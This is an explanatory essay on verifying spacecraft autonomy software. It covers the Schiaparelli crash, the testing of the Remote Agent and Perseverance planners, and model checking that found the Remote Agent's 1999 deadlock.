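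The parachute opened on time, at about twice the speed of sound. As it filled, it shook the lander so hard that the lander rotated faster than the inertial measurement unit could measure. The unit set a flag to indicate this and left it set for too long. While the flag was set, the navigation software added up the sensor's maximum rate as though the lander were spinning steadily in one direction, when it was rocking back and forth. By the end, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

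This caused no problem until the radar came on. The software calculated altitude by multiplying the distance the radar measured to the ground by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would have given an altitude of roughly minus 3.9 kilometres. A check comparing the radar with the inertial unit failed for more than five seconds. The designers had expected any such disagreement to come from the radar, but they had also reasoned that the lander couldn't land without it, so the software kept using the radar with the bad attitude estimate.

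Schiaparelli released its parachute because its calculated altitude was below zero, which met the condition for release. The engines fired, but the software shut them off after three seconds because the calculated altitude and speed met the condition for ending the burn. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up when the engines stopped. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at around 150 metres per second.

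The simulator could not have predicted this sequence reliably, because its parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that shake a lander at supersonic speed. When NASA and JPL ran their own, more detailed parachute model after the crash, a significant number of simulated cases exceeded the sensor's limit. ESA's simulations had given some warning before the flight, with rotation above 150 degrees per second in one case, but nobody followed it up by simulating the worst plausible conditions together.

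Hardware tests also missed the fault, because engineers couldn't feed motion to the inertial measurement unit on the test bench and watch the landing software respond. They used the unit only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its readings. Nobody tested the unit beyond its limit, and nobody recorded at delivery how long the flag stayed on. The team believed it stayed on for 15 milliseconds. ESA had also cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the test would not have revealed the shaking, because it would have been subsonic.

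The inquiry found four root causes: the parachute model, the flag and how the software handled it, too little attention to what might go wrong, and poor management of suppliers. The flight software met its specification, so this was largely a failure of validation. Tolker-Nielsen thinks that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and nobody would have found the other problems. The next mission would then have used a faulty parachute model that the successful landing seemed to confirm.

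Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding worst-case analysis to Monte Carlo runs. Engineers would change each important quantity in turn, measure the effect, and then test the lander with the worst expected values combined. This applies the end-point check from the attitude example to a system where nobody can prove that the worst case lies at an end point. The analysis would still depend on engineers including the right quantities. The inquiry also called for simple onboard checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude, and thought the lander might have been able to recover from its error with the instruments it had.

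### Guidance that changes in flight

NASA's engineers doubt that these methods will be enough for future guidance software. NASA's 2021 technical update describes a workshop the agency held with its European counterparts. Participants called for training in existing analysis methods, new tools where none exist, and shared benchmark problems so teams could compare results. Three years later, the working group behind the workshop concluded that the methods needed for the next generation of complex guidance systems were still not well enough established.

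Its most specific concern is controllers that adjust themselves in flight. Engineers calculate gain and phase margins for a controller with fixed gains. If an adaptive version of the controller in the example raised kp from 4 to 16 and left kd alone, the damping ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and the craft would overshoot a 10-degree correction by about 3 degrees. The original margins would no longer apply. Engineers would have to show that every adjustment the software might make is safe, which looks much like the problem of approving a planner. A neural network that commands the wheels directly raises a similar problem.

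The GNC V&V Working Group reports that no standard measure can yet replace the margins in the requirements for such systems. One candidate is the region of attraction, the set of starting conditions from which a controller is certain to recover. Another is reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach. The group also wants engineers to start V&V earlier, because projects often leave it until design changes are expensive.

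The paper is a call to action by specialists in the field, and it offers their judgement without measuring how often adaptive systems fail. As a counterexample, it mentions that companies already land reusable rocket stages with autonomous guidance, and did so before the space agencies. These companies can recover a stage, inspect it and fly again, whereas a Mars lander gets one attempt. Their success suggests that engineers can establish trust in advanced guidance when they can test it in repeated flights, but it doesn't provide a method for missions that get only one attempt.

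### Why missions accept these loops

Attitude control, fault protection and landing all do jobs that people on Earth could not do in time. These jobs are narrow enough to state in a sentence, such as pointing the craft at a target or reaching the ground gently. Attitude control has a mathematical theory behind it, and most fault protection has a safe state to fall back on. Landing fits this pattern least well, because theory covers its control loops but not how a parachute inflates, and the craft has no safe state to fall back on once the descent has begun.

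Managers have accepted incomplete evidence for autonomous landing because the only alternative is not to land, and the loss of two landers later exposed gaps in that evidence. By contrast, people on Earth can still write a rover's daily plan, though slowly, so a manager who doubts an onboard planner can leave the planning to them.

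## Why testing covers so little of a planner's behaviour

Nobody can review an onboard planner's plans in advance, so the people who have to approve the planner test it. They give it goals and a starting state, judge the plan it writes, then change something and try again. NASA tested the planner on its Deep Space 1 probe this way in the late 1990s, and the one on Perseverance in 2022. Both campaigns found many faults. But testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a planner might face, and a good plan in one situation is weak evidence that the planner will write a good one in a slightly different situation. It can also be hard to tell whether a plan is right.

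### Too many situations

Suppose 30 things can each go one of two ways during a rover's day. For example, a drive finishes on time or late, and a heater reaches its temperature or doesn't. There are 2 to the power of 30 possible days, or about 1.07 billion. Simulating them all at one second each would take 34 years.

One second per test is optimistic. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the software testbed that JPL used for Perseverance's planner. The testbed runs six times faster than real time, so simulating a Martian day takes about four hours, and one copy would take about half a million years to run the full set of tests. JPL can run several copies at once, but every extra two-way outcome doubles the number of tests.

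An attitude controller faces infinitely many combinations of angle, speed and inertia, but a few tests are enough because its behaviour changes smoothly. Untested cases, however many there are, are dangerous only if the software might do something different in them.

### When one watt-hour changes the plan

A planner often does behave differently there. For example, a rover might have three possible observations. Photographing a crater takes 60 watt-hours (Wh) of battery energy, and scientists value it at 10 points. A ridge takes 50 Wh and is worth 8, and a boulder takes 40 Wh and is worth 7. The planner picks the most valuable combination that the battery has enough energy for.

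With 100 Wh, the best plan is the crater and the boulder, which use all the energy and score 17. With 99 Wh, the rover doesn't have enough energy for both, and the best plan is the ridge and the boulder, which use 90 Wh and score 15. Losing one per cent of the energy has replaced the crater, the most valuable observation, with the ridge. The rover would turn to a different target and might need a different heater at a different time of day.

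| Energy available (Wh) | Best plan | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Nothing | 0 |
| 40 to 49 | Boulder | 7 |
| 50 to 59 | Ridge | 8 |
| 60 to 89 | Crater | 10 |
| 90 to 99 | Ridge and boulder | 15 |
| 100 to 109 | Crater and boulder | 17 |
| 110 to 149 | Crater and ridge | 18 |
| 150 or more | All three | 25 |

These jumps are correct behaviour, since the planner is supposed to switch to a better combination as soon as there is enough energy for one. But because of them, the end-point check that worked for the attitude controller doesn't work here. A tester who tried this planner at 95 and 115 Wh would see the ridge in both plans and might conclude that the rover always photographs it in that range, although it doesn't between 100 and 109 Wh.

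A narrow band like that one can contain a real fault. Suppose that turning straight from the crater to the boulder would sweep the camera across the Sun, and that the planner has no rule against it. Tests at 50, 75, 95 and 125 Wh would all pass, because none of the resulting plans includes that turn.

### Deciding whether a plan is correct

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the behaviour was correct. For an attitude controller, the oracle can be a measurement of how far the craft points from its target. A plan is harder to judge, and the difficulty depends on what the tester wants to know.

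The easiest check is whether the plan obeys the rules. A program can add up the energy for the ridge and the boulder, compare 90 with 99, and then check the next rule. This process is quick even for long plans.

Checking that no better plan exists is much harder, because the oracle has to compare the plan with the alternatives. With 30 possible observations there are again 1.07 billion selections, without counting different orders. Missions can accept a good plan that isn't the best one, so this gap may not matter much. The oracle's limits matter more when the planner returns no plan, because the tester has to find out whether the planner failed or the goals were impossible. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) points out that deciding this for an arbitrary set of goals is at least as hard as planning.

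Errors in the planner's model of the spacecraft are the hardest to catch. Suppose the crater uses 65 Wh instead of the model's 60, because the camera takes longer to warm up than the model assumes. With 100 Wh available, the planner chooses the crater and the boulder, which together use 105. An oracle that takes its figures from the same model will add 60 and 40 and pass the plan. A faster computer doesn't help here. Catching the error requires validation, which means checking the model against information from outside it, such as a measurement or an engineer's knowledge of the camera.

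### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent, written at JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center, controlled parts of the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in May 1999. The probe's mission was to test new technology, including an ion engine, which produces weak thrust for days at a time. Smith and colleagues describe the experiment as the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft.

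Controllers gave the Remote Agent goals instead of a timed sequence. The goals for the flight included spending an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

The planner turned these goals into a schedule using a model made up of constraints, such as that the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it. The probe needed pictures of asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner got a list of which asteroids to use from the navigation software and added a task for each set of pictures. If the craft would be pointing elsewhere, the planner added a turn, after getting the turn's duration from the attitude control software. When the planner couldn't resolve a conflict, it undid its most recent choice and tried another, which is called backtracking.

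The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands and checking that they had worked. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with its model to infer which components were healthy, and suggested repairs. If the executive couldn't repair a fault, it put the craft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan from the planner, typically allowing one to four hours.

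Before the flight, the testers had to build confidence that the planner would find a plan in time and that the plan would be correct.

### Choosing 267 cases out of 30 billion

Smith and colleagues described each test of the planner with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the health of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of the turns. Some parameters could take infinitely many values. A test engineer picked two to ten values for each, choosing likely boundaries where intuition suggested them and high, middle and low values elsewhere. These values still allow about 30 billion combinations, though some could never occur.

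The team reduced the number of tests with all-pairs testing, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once alongside every value of every other parameter. For example, three on/off switches have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs: one with every switch off, and three that each have a different pair of switches on. The saving grows with the number of parameters, and a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 of them. However, none of the four tests in the example has all three switches on, so a fault that needs all three would go unnoticed.

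All-pairs testing produced 126 cases. The team added 119 that each changed only one parameter of a case known to work, so that it could easily identify the cause of a failure, and 22 that tested the planner's interfaces, for a total of 267. Elsewhere, Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. Bernard and colleagues count about 269, which the team repeated for each of six software releases.

For ordinary code, testers can measure coverage as the share of instructions their tests execute. Smith and colleagues knew of no such measure for a planner's model. Their tests covered the model only in the sense that every allowed pair of chosen values came up in some test, and an engineer had chosen many of the values by intuition. The tests also stayed close to the two scenarios the team expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and one lasting six days. The team accepted that it would have very little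 confidence in the planner's response to other sets of goals.

Two programs served as oracles. One checked whether a plan had appeared within the time limit. The other checked the plan against requirements written in formal logic, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English translation. It also converted the planner's own constraints into logic and checked the plan against those. This could reveal that the search had broken a constraint, but not that the constraint was wrong. Catching errors in the model therefore depended heavily on the reviewed requirements, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these might have been incomplete or badly translated.

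The oracles detected failures but not their causes, which people had to work out. Each round of testing took about 5.6 weeks of work, including half a day to run the cases. Updating and debugging the tests took three weeks, mainly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing results and handling bug reports took most of the rest. Staff time ran out long before computer time, so the 34 years in the first example did not limit this campaign.

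Computer time limited the tests of the whole Remote Agent on realistic hardware. Testers ran only ten tests in four weeks on one testbed with flight hardware. Setting up a particular situation was also slow because the planner acted independently. Someone testing a timed sequence chooses the commands, but Pecheur notes that the situations an autonomous system gets into are hard to control from outside. To see a thruster fail during a turn, testers had to run the simulated mission for at least six hours, because the first turn in the standard scenario came about that late.

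### What the tests found and missed

Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports on the Remote Agent, of which 233 concerned the planner. About 45 per cent of those 233 were about the planner's model, and fewer than 10 per cent were about its search engine, the general-purpose part that another mission could reuse.

Smith and colleagues sorted the planner's known bugs by the tests that found them. Changing one parameter at a time exposed 104, and all-pairs testing exposed another 25. Interface tests and ordinary development work found 64 more, so the two main methods missed a third of the known bugs. Those two methods found 88 per cent of the most serious known bugs, which led to a wrong plan or no plan, but nobody knows how many bugs remained undiscovered.

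In early 1999, after formal testing had ended, the planner began to fail in new ways. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, count 22 late change requests, most of them for cases in which the planner ran out of time while searching. They give three reasons. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Mission managers had also asked for changes that led the team to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack between activities and made the planner backtrack more. And some failures depended on three quantities at once, in one case the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation session and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing can't reliably find a fault like that, although an equation relating the three quantities would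 have shown which values to test.

Smith and colleagues write in one place that the shorter scenario exposed no new bugs, but in another that it made the planner fail to find plans. Nayak and colleagues' description fits the second statement.

It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the time at which the planner might have to replan after a fault. This could be any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two new bugs. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the 48 hours, and wrote contingency procedures for such a failure.

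By then the team was leaving some known bugs unfixed. Its change board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because each fix would have altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests. The team often restricted the scenario instead, so that the bug wouldn't occur.

In flight, the planner immediately surprised its developers by following a different search path from the one they had seen on the ground. They later found that the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the testbed's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The plan was correct, and the planner showed no faults during the experiment, although a deadlock in the executive ended the first run early. Bernard and colleagues argue that the surprise was harmless because the team had tested how the planner handled each picture, even though it had never tested that set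 of pictures. Confidence in the parts can justify some confidence in the whole, but the late failures came from parts that worked separately and interfered with each other when time was short.

A few plans over a few days are a small sample, and Smith and colleagues concede that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability. They also wanted tests that covered any set of goals, since future missions wouldn't all fly a fixed scenario. They calculated that this would take about 140 parameters and that all-pairs testing with three values for each would need an easily manageable 175 cases. But many of the generated goals would be impossible to achieve, and people would have to separate those cases from the planner's real failures.

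### Gat's argument about equivalence classes

Gat had seen this technology at close range, as a co-author of the paper on an early version by Pell, Bernard and colleagues, *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype*. The argument that Gat made five years after the flight runs as follows:

1. People regard the verification and validation of autonomy software as an unsolved problem, largely because the software has too many possible states to test.
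2. Every nontrivial program has too many states to test.
3. Engineers nevertheless test traditional spacecraft software, by dividing its states into a manageable number of equivalence classes. Each class contains many states in which the software shows "qualitatively identical behavior", so a few tests can stand for all of them.
4. Engineers can divide the states of autonomy software in the same way.
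5. The number of states is therefore no special obstacle to testing autonomy software.

The second step is clearly right, since a program that stores just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion states. The fault-protection rule that switches to a spare unit above 14 watts illustrates the third step. Its inputs fall into two classes, so a tester can try one value from each, such as 13.9 and 14.1 watts. Gat also concedes that the common view is partly true, so the argument is about how hard the problem is.

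The fourth step is the doubtful one. The fault rule contains the number 14, so the tester can read the boundary in the code. The battery planner's boundaries include 90, 100 and 110 Wh, but none of these numbers appears in its code or its model. They emerge when the search compares combinations, and they depend on the goals' point values as well as on energy. If scientists cut the boulder's value from 7 points to 1, the boundary at 90 disappears, because the crater alone is then worth more than the ridge and the boulder together. A rover gets new goals, and therefore new boundaries, every day.

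To find the classes, a tester has to solve the planning problem at every level of energy. Using the planner for this would mean relying on the software under test to define its own tests. A slower, simpler program could try every combination, but only for small problems. There may also be too many classes to test. Three observations gave eight, one for each possible selection. Ten could give up to 1,024, and 30 up to about 1.07 billion, though in practice many selections would never be the best.

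The best reply on Gat's behalf is that the tester has picked the wrong classes. A tester can learn whether the rover might drain its battery without testing each plan separately. If the planner uses the same few lines of code to add up each plan's energy use and reject any total above the limit, the tester can try totals just below and just above that limit. For this requirement, all eight plans belong to one class. Smith and colleagues also define classes by the requirement under test. This approach works for any rule that a program can check in a finished plan. It doesn't help with a planner that runs out of time, as the Remote Agent's did in its late tests, or with a model that has the wrong figure for the crater.

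The 88 tests of replanning times give Gat more support. The engineers found useful classes in a real planner, which let these tests cover 172,800 start times. But they did this by hand, after the software had stopped changing, and for only one scenario and one varying quantity. They believed that the method could be automated and extended, but they also reported that no method yet existed for characterising what the Remote Agent would do in novel situations.

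Engineers can also design a planner whose classes are easier to find. Perseverance's scheduler takes activities in order of priority, puts each in the first place where it fits and never revises earlier placements. In the battery example, if the order is crater, ridge, boulder, this method includes the crater whenever there are at least 60 Wh. The plan still changes abruptly when there is enough energy for a lower-priority observation, but the most important one no longer drops out as energy rises, and a tester can trace any plan by going down the list once. The resulting plan is sometimes worse. With 99 Wh, the rover would photograph only the crater, for 10 points, when 15 were available. Parjan and Gaines attribute the choice of method to the need to save computing time on the rover, so easier testing may have been a side benefit.

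Gat is right that other software also has a huge number of states. But finding the classes seems much harder for a planner that searches freely than for a list of fault rules. How much harder depends on the planner's design and on how many of the finished plan's important properties a program can check.

### The bugs that remain

JPL's tests of Perseverance's planner look more like conventional software testing than the Remote Agent's tests do. Most took place in spring 2022, over a year after the rover landed, so the testers could adapt plans the rover had already carried out. They grouped 154 requirements into 32 sets of tests. In one test, activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer forced A to fail, and the planner correctly dropped C but still ran later activities that could go ahead without it.

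Engineers served as the test oracle, working out what should happen in each case and then searching the results for anything they hadn't expected or couldn't explain. This works better for small, artificial cases like the one above than for a full day on Mars, where it's harder to say in advance what the planner should do. The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating, where the planner had to interact with the rover's complicated thermal software. Some anomalies led to code fixes and others to workarounds, such as a new flight rule for the ground team.

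Testing always leaves some bugs behind. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) collects estimates of how many defects remain in software after release. The Space Shuttle's avionics software, which NASA checked exceptionally thoroughly, had about 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code. Software from leading companies has about 0.2. A broader survey found 1.4, and a survey of military systems found between 5 and 55.

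According to Chien, the Perseverance planner has about 56,000 lines of code. After testing, it would still contain five or six defects at the Shuttle's rate, about 11 at the rate for leading companies, and about 78 at 1.4 per thousand lines, which is more than the 57 anomalies the campaign found. These estimates are rough, because the surveys covered other kinds of software and defects range from a misspelt message to an error that loses the rover. A count per line of code also misses errors in a planner's model and daily goals, and the Remote Agent's testers found many of their problems in the model.

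The same rates apply to software that missions already trust, including fault protection and landing software, so they don't show that planners are unusually dangerous. In that respect they support Gat's position. But they also show that passing even a very good test campaign is no reason to think a planner is free of bugs.

### What learned components change

Machine learning makes each of these difficulties worse. NASA's slide presentation *Adaptive IV&V for Complex Software Systems* (2022) describes a growing tendency to express complex behaviour in data instead of code, and warns that data is less readable and changes more. The Remote Agent's model was also data, but an engineer could read a constraint about pointing the camera and judge whether it was right. The Remote Agent team found its 25 boundary times by reasoning about such constraints. A neural network stores what it has learned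 as a large set of numbers, and engineers can't normally tell from reading them where its behaviour will change.

Suppose a network estimates the scientific value of each target from a picture, and the planner then chooses as before. With 100 Wh, the crater and the boulder are the best plan as long as the crater scores more than 8. If a slight change in the light lowers the crater's score from 8.1 to 7.9, the plan switches to the ridge and the boulder, even though the battery charge is the same. A tester would now have to consider every picture the camera might take as well as every level of charge.

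The oracle problem also grows, because engineers can write down the rule that a plan must not drain the battery but would struggle to define what makes a rock interesting. They usually ask scientists to label examples and count how often the network agrees, so they don't know how well it will do on rocks unlike the examples. Retraining adds to the testing work, because it can change the network's response to pictures it handled well before, and the old test results no longer apply. Counting defects per thousand lines of code becomes almost meaningless when a short program runs a network with millions of learned values.

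A program can still check a finished plan for energy use or dangerous turns, regardless of how the planner produced it. Engineers relied on such checks when they reviewed the routes that Claude drew for Perseverance. These checks cover only the hazards that someone has written a rule for, and they are only as accurate as the model that predicts what the plan will do.

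## Formal verification: what it has found and where it stops

Formal verification uses exhaustive search or mathematical proof to check everything a program can do, whereas testing checks only a sample. It can do this only for a property that someone has stated precisely, and often only for a simplified description of the program. NASA researchers tried it on the Remote Agent two years before the flight and found errors that testing would probably have missed. During the flight, an error of the same kind stopped the Remote Agent.

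### A signal that comes too soon

Model checking automatically searches every state that a formal model can reach, looking for a violation of a stated property. It suits programs in which several processes run at once, because their errors often depend on which process acts first.

For example, a receiver process and a sender process might run on one computer. The receiver has two steps. It checks whether anything new has arrived and, if not, waits for a signal to wake it. The sender has one step, in which it records a new arrival and sends the signal. The signal has no effect unless the receiver is already waiting, and the sender does nothing more until it gets a reply. Neither process controls when the computer switches between them, so the sender's step can come before, between or after the receiver's two steps.

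| Order of steps | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, check | The check finds the new arrival, so the receiver carries on without waiting | Works |
| Check, wait, signal | The signal wakes the receiver | Works |
| Check, signal, wait | The signal comes before the receiver is waiting, and has no effect | Deadlock |

In the last case, the receiver waits for a signal that was already sent, and the sender waits for the receiver. Programmers can prevent this with a critical section, which makes the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt. The signal then comes either before both or after both, and either order works.

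Testing often misses such an error because the gap between the check and the wait is short. If the signal had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into the gap on each run, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 test runs would all miss the error. A model checker tries that order of events however unlikely it is.

Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. A model checker searches states instead of orders, which takes less work because many orders lead to the same state. If a state records only how many steps each process has completed, two processes have 121 states and three have 1,331. But each added variable multiplies the number of states, and a counter that rises without limit makes it infinite. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion, and they try to limit it through abstraction, which means leaving details out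 of the model.

### Five errors before the flight

In April and May 1997, a software engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the SPIN model checker to part of the Remote Agent's executive, the program that carried out plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work and the group's work after the flight.

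SPIN couldn't read LISP, the language of the executive, so the group wrote a model by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500 and including only a few tasks. The modelling took 12 person-weeks and the verification about one more week. SPIN itself typically ran for only half a second to 20 seconds, exploring between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

The model covered how tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft. A task that needs the camera on has to lock that condition in a table so that another task can't turn the camera off. A monitoring process compares the table with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupts any task whose condition has failed. The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that when a locked condition fails, every task relying on it stops.

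Neither property held. One failed because the monitor could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not the release. Three errors broke the other property. One was the error in the table above, in which a condition failed after the monitor had found nothing new but before it began waiting, so it missed the signal. The group recommended a critical section.

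The group found five errors. The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but the detailed account describes four concurrency errors and a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors without the group's work, and that one of them was a major design flaw.

All five errors were in the LISP code as well as in the model. But the group had simplified the code to build the model without proving that the model kept all of the code's errors, so finding no errors with SPIN would not have shown that the code was correct.

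### The deadlock in space

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. When a simulated failure made a camera appear to be stuck on, it made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using.

At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on time. Its executive had stopped issuing commands, although other parts were still running and the spacecraft was healthy. The engineers collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to a JPL statement in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). By then the experiment had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists this first run as 29 hours long, which includes about nine hours after the engineers noticed the problem.

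By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the cause. The code had no critical section around the check for a new event and the wait that followed. A process in the executive had checked, found no event, and missed a signal that came just before it began to wait. The process that sent such signals was waiting for one from the first, so neither could continue. The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, said there had been about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth.

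The team wrote a patch, but the mission did not send it because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. The Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May with the error still in its code. In six hours it met the remaining objectives, including handling three more simulated failures. It reset an electronics unit, identified a fault in a sensor rather than in the device being measured, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck off.

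### A weekend with the source code

That same Friday, the Ames group received the executive's source code and a challenge to find the error with formal methods. Its members had not spoken to the flight team that week and knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. They gave themselves until Monday, when the flight team would return.

Some of them read the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to the rest of the group, explaining how the code worked but not where they thought the error was. This second team spent most of its time understanding the code, then wrote a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after its 1997 work, translated the model for SPIN. On Sunday morning the check found the deadlock that had happened in flight.

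In the real program, a counter goes up by one with every signal. To keep the model small and its number of states finite, the group made the counter return to zero after every third signal. This could make the model checker's results wrong, since three signals in a row would look like none. Later the group built a tool that replaced the counters with a record of whether they were equal, which was all the program needed. The tool used automated logic to ensure that the simplified program still covered everything the original could do.

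### How much the case proves

The 1997 work is good evidence that model checking finds serious errors that testing misses, and the flight showed that at least one kind of error it found could occur in practice. For Muscettola, the deadlock showed instead why the team had tested the software in space and not only on the ground. The flight did expose the error, but the deadlock interrupted the experiment for three days, and a lander with the same error in its descent software could not have made a second attempt.

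NASA would have needed a much larger effort to avoid the deadlock by continuing the 1997 work. Havelund and colleagues explain that they were evaluating the technology and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The code that deadlocked was written after their analysis ended. Their warning about the monitor did not keep the same mistake out of this later code, though a simple rule for programmers might have.

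The weekend exercise is weaker evidence than it looks because the group had seen the error before. Members of both teams noticed that the suspicious code resembled the code from 1997, which greatly helped them narrow the search. Java PathFinder then confirmed a suspicion people had formed by reading the code. The result was useful because it turned a guess into a sequence of steps anyone could check, but it doesn't show that the tool could have searched the entire executive.

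The deadlock was also an ordinary programming error, of a kind that any program with several processes can have, whether or not it makes plans. This gives some support to Gat's view that verifying autonomy software is less exceptional than people assumed. It provides little evidence about whether model checking can show that a planner makes good decisions.

### What missions have used since

Chien surveyed how missions verified autonomy software that had flown or, in Perseverance's case, was about to fly. He found that they relied mainly on testing and human review, and that the only formal method most of them used was static code analysis.

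| Software | Main job | Formal methods before use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Planning, execution and diagnosis | Model checking of part of the executive |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft, on Earth Observing-1 | Choosing and planning observations | Static analysis, and checks generated from the planner's rules |
| WATCH, on the Mars Exploration Rovers | Image analysis | Static analysis |
| AEGIS, on three generations of Mars rover | Choosing targets in images | Static analysis |
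| IPEX, a small satellite | Planning and image processing | Static analysis |
| Perseverance's planner | Scheduling the rover's day | Static analysis |

A static analyser checks a program's code, without running it, for errors such as reading beyond the end of a list or using a variable that has no value yet. Brat, Denney and colleagues explain in *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems* that such tools generally aim to cover every path through the program, so if one clears an operation, errors of the kind it checks for can't occur there. This coverage leads to false alarms, and a tool that flags half of all operations isn't worth using.

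Static analysis might show that Perseverance's planner never reads past the end of its list of activities, but it can't show that a plan leaves enough energy for the night. On Earth Observing-1, most problems during operations came from systems engineering rather than the coding errors these tools find. The tools may have already removed those errors, but the remaining problems needed some other method.

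Curiosity's general flight software is an exception to the pattern. JPL used SPIN to look for concurrency errors in the critical code and generated other parts of the software automatically from higher-level descriptions.

### Four obstacles

Chien gives four reasons why missions don't use formal methods more.

To prove that a planner writes valid plans, engineers must formally specify its model, its algorithm, and what counts as a valid plan. Writing these specifications takes a great deal of effort, and they can be wrong. Mars Polar Lander's specification was incomplete, so the lander would probably still have crashed even if engineers had proved that its code met that specification.

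Formal methods have difficulty representing the mix of quantities in a space mission. A rover photographing a crater has a camera that is either on or off, a battery charge that varies continuously, and a pointing direction that has to avoid the Sun. Some events take milliseconds and others take hours. Chien accepts that practical problems are usually bounded, so engineers don't need the most general forms of logic, but he thinks the available forms still need to improve.

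Proving that two activities never overlap may mean examining every order in which a plan's activities could occur. Ten activities have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. Engineers can instead search some of the orders for violations, which often finds errors faster than testing does. But even if a partial search finds no errors, there may be some in the orders it didn't check.

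*Expertise.* World-class specialists analysed the concurrency of Curiosity's software. In the Remote Agent work, modelling 3,000 lines of code took 12 person-weeks. As a rough estimate, modelling the 56,000 lines of Perseverance's planner at that rate would take more than four person-years. Tools have improved since 1997, and a specialist would probably model only the most important parts, but the team would also have to update the model whenever the code changed.

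Chien nevertheless considers formal methods essential. As autonomy software grows more complex, the number of test cases explodes and people can no longer review everything, so formal methods may be the best remaining chance of making it reliable. This argument rests on the limits of testing and review, but formal proofs can also become exponentially harder as programs grow. The argument is much stronger if engineers can divide the proof into parts.

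Engineers can sometimes use compositional verification to check programs separately, without considering all their combined states. For example, they might first prove that a planner never schedules more than 100 watt-hours of activity, then prove that the executive keeps the battery above its minimum if every plan respects this limit. Brat and colleagues reported promising results in 2006 on models of spacecraft rendezvous and docking. However, *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) still found a lack of methods that combined different kinds of verification to cover a whole autonomous system.

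### Planning models and rational agents

Brat and colleagues expected a planner's search engine to change little between missions, so engineers could verify it once and reuse the result. But engineers would have to validate the planner's model for each new spacecraft, and on the Remote Agent the model had caused far more of the reported problems than the engine had.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a statement by a working group of the engineering body IEEE, still listed techniques for verifying planners and schedulers as a research need.

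Researchers have gone further with rational agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a model checker that runs the agent's actual program through every combination of information it might receive. The number of combinations stays manageable because the agent leaves continuous control to other software. A satellite's agent, for instance, only needs to know whether the satellite has left its path, not its exact position. Ten such yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations.

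The researchers could not prove that the satellite would stay on its path, because a broken fuel line might push it off. They could prove that if the agent believed it was off the path, it would form an intention to return. Some failed proofs exposed bugs. In one case, the agent received a request to move somewhere else while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, and it tried to go to both places at once.

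These proofs cover the agent's choices, not their results. A version of Schiaparelli's software written as an agent could have passed such a check, because the software calculated that the lander was below the ground, and releasing a parachute is a reasonable choice for a lander that has already landed. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit and treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate question. They compare their approach with aircraft certification, which usually assumes that a well-informed pilot will try to fly safely. Engineers can check whether a well-informed agent will try to act safely.

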